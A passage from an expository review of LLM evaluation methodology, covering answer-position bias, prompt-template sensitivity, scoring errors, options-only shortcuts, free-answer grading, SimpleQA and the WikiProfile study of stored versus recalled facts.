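A multiple-choice exam has another arbitrary feature, which is the letter that happens to label the correct answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models, most of them open, on MMLU and two other exams. In one experiment they rearranged the options so that every correct answer in MMLU had the same letter. These are three of the zero-shot results:

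| Model | Original key | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |

LLaMA-30B trailed GPT-3.5 by 14 points with the original answer key but led by 3 points when the correct answer was always A. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on 11 models in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. Llama 2 7B rose from last place with the original key, at 41.8%, to first when the answer was always A, at 66.4%.

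A model could prefer the letter A or whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one run, so that the first option might be labelled C, and in another removed the letters and had the model choose an option's text. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four accuracies to measure bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the bias.

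That conclusion is convincing for GPT-3.5 but weaker for the open models. Several still had a strong bias without letters, and removing the letters slightly increased the bias in the larger Llama 2 models. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare symbols and then shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. Bias changed unpredictably in both cases, and they could not determine how much each source contributed.

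Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-3.5's bias only from 5.5 points to 4.5, and telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help.

#### Separating the letter from the answer

Zheng and colleagues' own correction, PriDe, works much like contextual calibration but estimates the bias from real questions. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter $d_i$ is proportional to a general preference for that letter times the model's belief in the option text $o$ beside it:

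$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(o)$$

To estimate the preference, the evaluator runs a question several times and rotates the options so that each text appears once beside each letter. Averaging the logarithms of a letter's probabilities over these runs cancels the influence of the texts:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid \text{rotation } r)\right)$$

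For an invented question with two options, "Moon" and "Sun", the model gives A 70% and B 30% when "Moon" is A, and A 60% and B 40% when "Sun" is A. It chooses A both times, so its answer depends entirely on the order. The formula gives a prior of about 65% for A and 35% for B. Dividing by the prior and rescaling gives "Moon" 55% in both orders. The model therefore assigns "Moon" a slightly higher probability once its bias towards A is removed, which the bias had hidden when "Sun" was A.

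Rotating four options requires four runs per question. PriDe rotates the options for only a small share of the questions, then uses the average prior from those to correct the rest. Rotating 5% of the questions adds about 15% more runs to the whole exam. The correction mostly changed low-confidence answers, and it turned more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse.

#### What happens to the ranking

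A strong preference for one letter can decide many of a model's answers but barely change its total score, because an ordinary answer key uses all four letters and the model tends to lose points on some questions as it gains them on others. This would explain why shuffling the options changed C-Eval totals by less than a point.

Alzahrani and colleagues found larger effects when they shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, which they had checked by hand for options such as "all of the above". Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth. From the accuracies they list, 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. But the three subjects together have only about 300 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Several of the models also had similar scores, so some of the swaps could be due to chance, though Yi-6B's fall is harder to explain that way.

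Other changes to MMLU hardly affected the ranking. Removing the subject's name from the prompt made little difference, and neither did ending it with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". Alzahrani and colleagues also tried replacing the exemplars with trivial questions, or with questions from another subject, and this had little effect. The usual exemplars therefore seem to help mainly by showing the format, since an example about chemistry doesn't help a model answer a question about law in any other way.

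They report, probably mistakenly, that accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points when all five exemplars had the same answer letter. For the small model phi-2, they compare 56.8% with normal exemplars to 37% to 42% with one-letter exemplars. The lower scores come from the three hand-checked subjects, where phi-2 scored only 37.6% with no exemplars, compared with 54.5% on the full exam. The 56.8% looks like a score for the full exam, so most of the drop would reflect harder subjects.

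Switching from answer letters to answer texts changes models' scores much more than their ranking. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on MMLU with letters and 60.6% with answer texts (the cloze format). Across 70 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92. However, the models ranged from half a billion to 236 billion parameters, and such a wide range produces a high correlation even if models of similar ability often swap ranks.

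### When the scoring rule misses the answer

A template also affects how a model phrases its reply, so an extraction rule that works for one template may fail for another, as Molfese and colleagues found with free-form chain-of-thought replies. The resulting lower score then looks like a change in the model.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time under two templates, but the answer-extraction rule misses 1% of replies under the first and 8% under the second. If the misses are equally common among right and wrong answers, the scores will be 59.4% and 55.2%. An evaluator would report that the template changed accuracy by about 4 points, even though the model answered equally well under both.

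Hua and colleagues tested whether errors of this kind explain the earlier findings. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase prompts, producing 12 templates for each test. For multiple-choice questions, the templates differed in their instructions, their use of letters or numbers, and the required answer format. They ran the tests on seven instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

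The team first scored the open models' multiple-choice answers by likelihood. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as judge, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of about half a point.

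The ranking of the models became more stable too. For every pair of templates, Hua and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the averages:

| Test | Likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
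| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Hua and colleagues found similar stability in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, from the generation that had seemed so fragile in 2023, so newer models are not the reason for it. When the judge replaced rule-based scoring, the model's standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. Its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56% because rule-based scoring had missed about a third of its correct answers.

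#### How far the argument reaches

There is strong evidence that rigid scoring inflated sensitivity. Gemma 2's worst score of 25% is what guessing would give, so the likelihood rule apparently failed to capture the model's answers under that template. This isn't surprising, because several templates instructed the model to write a phrase such as "The answer is" before the option, while a likelihood rule measures the probability of each option immediately after the prompt.

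On MATH, Hua and colleagues used a rule that simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equivalent. The ranking correlation was 0.96 whether this rule or a language model judged the answers. A rule that allows for different ways of writing the same answer can evidently be as stable as a language model, and it costs less.

The judge was reliable where answers were short and clear. On the same scale as in Molfese and colleagues' study, its agreement with human annotators was 97.9 for ARC-Challenge and 98.5 for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without options. It was only 67.0 for NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories. The three annotators agreed with one another only slightly more there, at 68.7 on a similar scale, so the answers were probably ambiguous.

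The rankings are also less settled than the seven-model figures suggest. On GPQA, the correlation with the judge was only 0.50 for the four open models, and it rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added three commercial ones. Clearly stronger models will stay at the top under any template, which raises the correlation without making the close comparisons more certain.

Nor does a stable total mean stable answers. The human annotators marked replies to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. The share of questions on which a model was either always right or always wrong was:

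| Test | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |

On nearly half of the GPQA questions, at least one template changed whether the model was right. Gemma 2 may have been close to guessing on these, since GPQA is very hard for a model of its size. The high figure for SimpleQA is encouraging for measuring factual recall, although it also counts facts that the model never got right. One sensible template is probably enough to estimate the percentage of facts a model can produce, but an evaluator should try several to find out whether it has stored a particular fact.

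Finally, Hua and colleagues never changed the order of the options, and in the multiple-choice tests they used no exemplars whose order could matter. Their results therefore don't bear on the letter and exemplar effects. They also don't help with base models, many of which can't write an answer clear enough for a judge to mark.

### Newer models

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared different kinds of prompt change directly. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three tests with fixed answers (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench) and on three surveys of opinions and values. They measured consistency, which for each question is the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer:

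$$C = \frac{\max_y n(y)}{N}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of variants that led to answer $y$, and $N$ is the number of variants. On the three tests with fixed answers, the averages were:

| Change to the prompt | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Logically equivalent instruction | 94.3% |
| Paraphrase | 93.8% |
| Synonyms | 93.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% |
| Layout (separators, spacing, capitals) | 87.3% |
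| Numbers or symbols instead of letters | 82.7% |
| Order of the options | 48.5% |

The figures for wording support Hua and colleagues. WikiProfile, a study of how models recall facts, also found no significant effect of phrasing. Changes to layout and labels are still a problem, since they changed the answer in roughly one case in six or eight. Some answers will have changed from one wrong answer to another, so the effect on accuracy should be smaller.

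The figure for option order should be read with more caution. If an evaluator compares letters without matching them to the option texts, a model that always chooses the same text will appear inconsistent whenever that text moves to a different letter. The 48.5% consistency is so far below the others that this may partly explain it. Earlier experiments give good reason to think that option order matters, but they don't suggest that it changes half of a model's answers.

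Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, found that layout had large effects even when they controlled for option order. They tested models on questions about images, using 48 layouts that combined four kinds of label, four kinds of punctuation after the label and three ways of separating the options. They rotated the options in each question to cancel any preference for a position. On one dataset, switching between two layouts moved LLaVA-OV from second-last place to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points.

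Larger and more recent models varied much less. These are results on V*Bench, a test that requires finding small details in high-resolution images:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2% | 61.4% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 71.8% | 4.2 |

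Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Gemma model varied more than the smaller one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 32-billion one under 7 of the 48 layouts. GPT-5.2-mini, which scores about 10 points higher than GPT-5.2-nano on average, beat it under all 48. Layout can change which of two models scores higher when they are close, but is much less likely to do so when the gap is wide.

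Rosenthal and colleagues found that failure to follow instructions didn't explain the effect, which suggests that scoring isn't the only cause. They traced part of it to tokenisation. Some tokenisers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" the model must produce never appears in the prompt. Models with such tokenisers often did worse under those layouts. Gemma 3, whose tokeniser always keeps the label separate, had the smallest variation in accuracy in the main comparison.

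In the newer experiments, paraphrasing an instruction has little effect on the score of an instruction-tuned model, as long as the scoring method can handle different replies. Messing's range of 1.4 points across four wordings on MMLU is typical. Changing the labels or layout can still shift a score by several points, and changing the position of the correct option can still alter individual answers. It is uncertain how far these findings hold for the strongest models of late 2026, because the most recent models tested are small versions of GPT-5.2.

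### A range of templates instead of one

Sclar and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the range of scores across plausible layouts. They make an exception for product developers, who can choose one layout that works and keep it. The recommendation matters most when a report compares models, because their ranking may depend on the layout.

The range depends only on the two most extreme templates, so it provides little information about the typical score. The full distribution is more informative. The median is the score a user can expect from an ordinary prompt, and a low percentile shows the effect of an unlucky choice. The top of the distribution matters most for finding out which facts a model has stored, for the same reason that OLMES keeps the higher of two scores.

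The obstacle is cost. Running MMLU's test set with 100 templates takes about 1.4 million answers. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, proposed a cheaper method called PromptEval. It gives each template only a sample of the questions and fills in the missing results with a statistical model. In its simplest form, the probability that the language model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$ is

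$$P(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. Psychologists use the same formula, known as the Rasch model, for human exams, with a person's ability in place of the template.

PromptEval needs fewer answers because it shares information between templates. Suppose two templates each score 60% on their own samples of questions, but under other templates the language model answers 50% of the first sample correctly and 70% of the second. PromptEval would infer that the first template works better because its questions were harder, whereas simple averages would rate the two equally. It then estimates each template's accuracy on the whole exam from the observed answers and the predicted probability that each missing answer would be correct. The estimates for all 100 templates form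 the distribution. Polo and colleagues got accurate percentiles for 100 templates on MMLU with about as many answers as two ordinary runs need, or 2% of the full total.

FormatSpread concentrates its evaluations on the best and worst layouts and gives little information about those in between, while PromptEval estimates the whole distribution of scores. The simple form of PromptEval assumes that a good template helps on all questions alike. A template that makes a model more likely to choose the letter A would violate this assumption, because it helps when A is correct and hurts otherwise.

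Both methods also depend on which templates the evaluator includes. For the same model, near-identical paraphrases will give a narrow distribution of scores, while templates with odd separators and symbols will give a wide one. Scoring errors also carry over into the estimates. If the scoring rule can't parse the replies to ten of the 100 templates, PromptEval will estimate low scores for those ten, and the bottom of the distribution will reflect parsing failures rather than the model's errors.

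## Choosing an answer or producing it: the WikiProfile study

A common objection to multiple-choice exams such as MMLU and C-Eval is that they test recognition, whereas chatbot users need the model to produce the answer. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much the options reveal about the answer and how far scores fall without them. In 2026, the WikiProfile study tested recognition and recall on the same facts.

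### Answering without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, deleted the questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and showed models only the four options. The exemplars in the prompt also had no question, only options and the correct letter. A model that needs the question should do no better than one that always picks the test's most common answer letter. The four open models they tested, the largest being Llama 2 70B, significantly beat this baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Llama 2 did best on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. Of the three tests, only HellaSwag has right answers written by people and wrong answers written by a model, so differences in style may have given the answer away.

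Memorisation doesn't seem to explain these results. Balepur and colleagues restored the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, left them blank or removed them. A model that had memorised the exam could still give the right letter, but accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly. This check would miss a model that had trained on the questions with shuffled options. The models also did worse on MMLU and ARC when they judged each option separately, so comparing the options must have helped them.

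The models' high options-only scores partly reflect a kind of knowledge, not just shortcuts. When asked to invent a question that fitted the options and then answer it, the models did about as well on MMLU and ARC as with the options alone. The researchers read 43 of the ARC questions that Llama 2 had invented and that had led it to the correct option. Of these, 42% tested the same knowledge as the original question, which the model had not seen.

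Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without the question. On options it had not seen in training, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where blind guessing scores 25% and about 11%. Even after the first section's correction for guessing, these scores would imply that the model knew 19% of the answers on MMLU and about a third of those on MMLU-Pro.

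The MMLU-Pro result counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion, made when they introduced the exam, that more options leave less room for shortcuts. GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the extra wrong options, and a trained model can apparently tell many of them from the originals. But the experiment shows only that the options contain clues. A model that can read the question may not use them, so subtracting 14 points from every MMLU score would be wrong.

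### Grading a free answer against a reference

The obvious remedy is to remove the options and have the model write its answer. Chandak and colleagues then have a second model compare the reply with a reference answer, a method they call answer matching. Hua and colleagues also graded replies this way. This is easier than judging a reply without a reference, because the second model is given the correct answer.

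They first tested the method on the replies of a 7-billion-parameter model to hard MATH problems, where a program can reliably check free answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program on Scott's π, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
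| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text (cloze) | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice grade differed from the program's, the model had chosen the right option but given a wrong free answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, because answer matching grades the same reply that the program checks, while multiple choice grades a separate attempt, which could turn out differently even if the two formats were equally hard.

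On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where no program can check the answers, people graded the replies. Grades from recent models matched the human grades about as well as the human graders agreed with one another. Removing the answer options lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by more than 20%, and the best model reached only 60%. It also changed some models' ranks; Gemma 3 27B, for example, fell considerably on MMLU-Pro.

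Many exam questions make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to have a single answer, which removed more than half of them and left a larger share of science and engineering questions. A free-answer score on the remaining questions is therefore not directly comparable to a score on the full exam. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the grader with vague replies or several answers at once.

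To deal with this problem, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 suitable items from C-Eval, MMLU and four similar exams. Each item became a multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open question, with three wordings of each. A model solved an item in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, a small model, solved only 12% of the items in all four formats.

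Rewriting errors account for some of this, since human reviewers judged that about 8% of a sample of rewrites didn't preserve the intended answer. But extra training on multiple-choice questions mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and barely changed the share of items solved in all four formats, while training on all the formats raised that share to 20%. A developer can therefore improve a model's multiple-choice score without making it much better at using the same knowledge in other formats.

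### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI instead wrote new free-response questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have one indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept only those where the two answers matched. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, based on a further check of 1,000.

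The writers also kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A SimpleQA score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a model can recall 40% of facts in general.

A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On MMLU, letter scoring turns every hesitation into a guess, but here a model can say it doesn't know. The headline score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted, this simplifies to

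$$F = \frac{2}{1/c + a/c} = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

In the first results, GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 38.2% of all questions right, for a score of 38.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% and got 28.9% of all questions right, for a score of 35.0%. Claude was more accurate on the questions it attempted (44.5%, compared with about 38.6% for GPT-4o). The score therefore reflects both how much a model can recall and how readily it guesses. The share of all questions answered correctly is a more useful measure of recall alone, though it may understate what a model that often declines to answer could have produced.

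Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that the original SimpleQA set was repetitive and contained wrong answers. It had 119 questions on when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of its questions asked for a date. To make *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, questions whose sources disagreed, and questions whose source websites restrict the use of their content for AI. They also balanced the topics and types of answer.

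The grading also changed. Numerical answers now have an accepted range, so 8,333 is marked correct when the true figure is 8,282. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, which stops a model from scoring by listing guesses.

When choosing among similar questions, the team preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This can lower the scores of these models and closely related ones. GPT-4o and two Claude 4 models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the original set, but the Gemini models' scores changed little.

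In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3%. With search tools, models scored close to 100%, so the test measures recall only if the evaluator switches the tools off. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, FACTS Parametric, with questions on topics many users ask about. Wikipedia supports every answer, so a model's training data probably included the facts.

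A wrong answer on any of these tests doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to retrieve it.

### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell the two apart. In their title, an empty shelf is a fact that the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact that it stored but can't reach. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and ten questions about each. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. With partly invented wording, the ten questions would be:

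| What it tests | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Complete the source text | The Wikipedia paragraph, cut off after "Oasis played their first gig at" |
| Encoding | Answer a question in context | The same paragraph without its last sentence, then "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" |
| Knowledge | Direct question, in two wordings | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" |
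| Knowledge | Reverse question, in two wordings | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" |
| Recognition | Multiple-choice versions of the four knowledge questions | The same questions with four options |

A direct question asks for the item that comes second in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first. The two encoding tasks roughly recreate the context in which the model would have encountered the fact during training, without showing the answer.

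Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote the questions and checked them with Google Search. The team discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous or had several right answers. They then reviewed the most suspicious of the remaining facts by hand and removed fewer than 2% of the total.

They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, ranging from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered with and without thinking. For GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, which aren't trained to think, "with thinking" meant a chain-of-thought prompt. Every model gave eight replies to each question at a temperature of 1, for a total of about 4.5 million replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and the grade for question $q$ is

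$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect replies. Refusals and partly correct replies don't count either way. A model passes a question if $g(q)$ is above 0.5, which takes at least five correct replies if all eight count.

A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and *known* if it passes all four knowledge questions:

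$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the set of encoding tasks for fact $f$, and $Q_f$ is the set of knowledge questions. The researchers always tested encoding with the model's thinking turned off, so that it couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

Suppose a model completes the Oasis paragraph correctly seven times out of eight. It answers both direct questions correctly six times, but the reverse questions only two and three times. The fact is encoded but not known. If thinking raises both reverse questions to six correct replies and the direct ones stay above half, the fact counts as known with thinking. The possible combinations give five knowledge profiles, with these shares of all facts for four of the models:

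| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
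| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |

A sixth combination, not encoded but known without thinking, accounted for at most 0.5% of facts in any model. Calderon and colleagues attribute it to noise and leave it out.

### Stored but out of reach

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, they encoded but failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% and 12%. Three quarters of the facts that GPT-5 still didn't know with thinking were encoded. The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on both counts.

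Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves encoding but not necessarily recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the largest model had encoded far more facts, so it had more chances to fail at recall. It directly recalled 47% of its encoded facts, compared with 6% for the smallest. So recall also improved with size in this family, although it remained poor.

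Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. The researchers measured popularity by page views and compared the least and most visited fifths of the pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from unpopular pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of those from unpopular pages and 84.6% of those from popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier researchers had often attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. That explanation still fits the small Gemma models, whose encoding gaps were much larger.

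Most models also did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. Earlier work had named this the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. But when the questions came with four options, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

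Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in both directions and had trouble only recalling it. That doesn't quite follow, because when "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from the band's name and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. It could do this for each option and never need the link from the club to the band.

The wrong options may also have made some reverse questions easy. One printed example asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question itself rules out. The multiple-choice results show that these models could recognise answers they couldn't produce, but not how the models stored those answers.

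Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for unpopular pages and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, leaving a 2-point gap between the two. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall without thinking, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model reach stored facts.

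### How much depends on the definitions

"Encoded" is much easier to satisfy than "known". The first takes one pass in two attempts and the second takes four passes in four. Calderon and colleagues chose this on purpose, because one success is evidence that a fact is stored, whereas someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is put. But the choice produces a gap by itself. If a model had a 90% chance of passing every task, and the tasks were independent, the shares would be

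$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99 \qquad\qquad P(\text{known}) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

This is a gap of 33 points, about the size of GPT-5's, for a model that is equally accurate on every task. Results on the same fact are not really independent, so the definitions alone would produce a smaller gap, but probably not a negligible one.

GPT-5's results show roughly how much the strict definition matters. Without thinking, it passed all four questions for about 65% of its encoded facts and both direct questions for 83%. Requiring only the direct questions would cut its recall failures from about 35% of encoded facts to 17%, so about half of the failures come from also requiring the reverse direction. The rest are harder to attribute to a strict test, because one of the two direct questions stays close to the wording of the source.

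The researchers also tested other thresholds. Even at 0.99, where every counted reply must be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and over 10% of facts were known only with thinking. This shows that the exact threshold isn't crucial, but it doesn't address the difference between passing one task and passing all of them.

The encoding tasks also give the model a paragraph of context, typically about 100 words, which may help it guess. The pipeline was designed to exclude guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma model passed for only 14% of the facts, so the context evidently doesn't make most answers easy to guess. A stronger model could still guess more of them from the same context. Testing a model on facts from after its training would show how often it can pass without having stored the facts.

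Excluding refusals from the grade can inflate it. A model that gives one correct reply and declines seven times gets a perfect grade on that question. Such cases can't matter much overall, because refusals and partial answers made up less than 5% of replies.

A bigger concern is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, graded the replies and was one of the models tested. A second grader, GPT-5, agreed with it on 98.2% of 4,160 replies, and most of the disagreements involved refusals or partial answers. This is good evidence that the grades don't depend on which of the two models assigns them, though both could make the same mistakes. Questions written by Gemini could still suit Google's models slightly better, so small differences between Gemini and GPT models deserve some caution.

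Finally, all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. The 95% to 98% figures describe fairly prominent, single-step facts, so they don't imply that models have stored nearly everything worth knowing. The share would probably be lower for company records, local history or specialist medicine.

### What this means for MMLU and C-Eval

A model that answers an MMLU or C-Eval question correctly has chosen the right option, perhaps with help from the other three, but it may not be able to produce the answer without seeing the options. The score therefore probably overestimates free recall. Correcting for blind guessing doesn't fix this, because a model can also recognize the right answer or use clues in the options. Applying the same correction to every model wouldn't work either, because the models' rankings change when the options are removed.

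The size of the problem probably differs between exams. People wrote most of the options in MMLU and C-Eval, so these may reveal less about the answer than the machine-written ones in MMLU-Pro. A trained model scored 39% on MMLU without seeing the questions. That score is the best available guide for C-Eval, which has the same format and similar sources, but the figure for C-Eval could differ.

A wrong answer is equally hard to interpret. Developers might take a low score in a subject as a sign that the model needs more training text on it, but if the model has already stored the facts, training that improves access to them may help more. Developers can use WikiProfile to distinguish missing facts from stored facts the model fails to recall, which they can't do with an exam that tests each fact once, in one direction. Testing one leading model with WikiProfile costs about $500.

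Multiple-choice options may also hide much of the benefit of thinking. On MMLU questions without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found chain-of-thought added only about 2 points for GPT-4o. On WikiProfile, thinking turned 15% of all facts from unknown to known for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-5. These are newer models under a stricter test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a list of options already contains the name the model would otherwise have to retrieve, so the model has less need to think.

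## Why thinking first helps a model recall a fact

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question has no steps to work through. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 with thinking switched off and 2018, the correct year, with it on. Written reasoning helps on BBH because it splits a long problem into short steps, but that can't be why thinking helped here, or with most of the WikiProfile facts that models recalled only with thinking.

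*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what thinking contributes to factual recall. It uses models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the stored facts are the same in both modes.

### A hundred answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which inserts names into fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They chose four templates, on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode, without a search tool, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers.

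They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had used it for Codex, which solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. An evaluator could draw k answers and check whether any is right, but the result would vary a lot from draw to draw. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of answers, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

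$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

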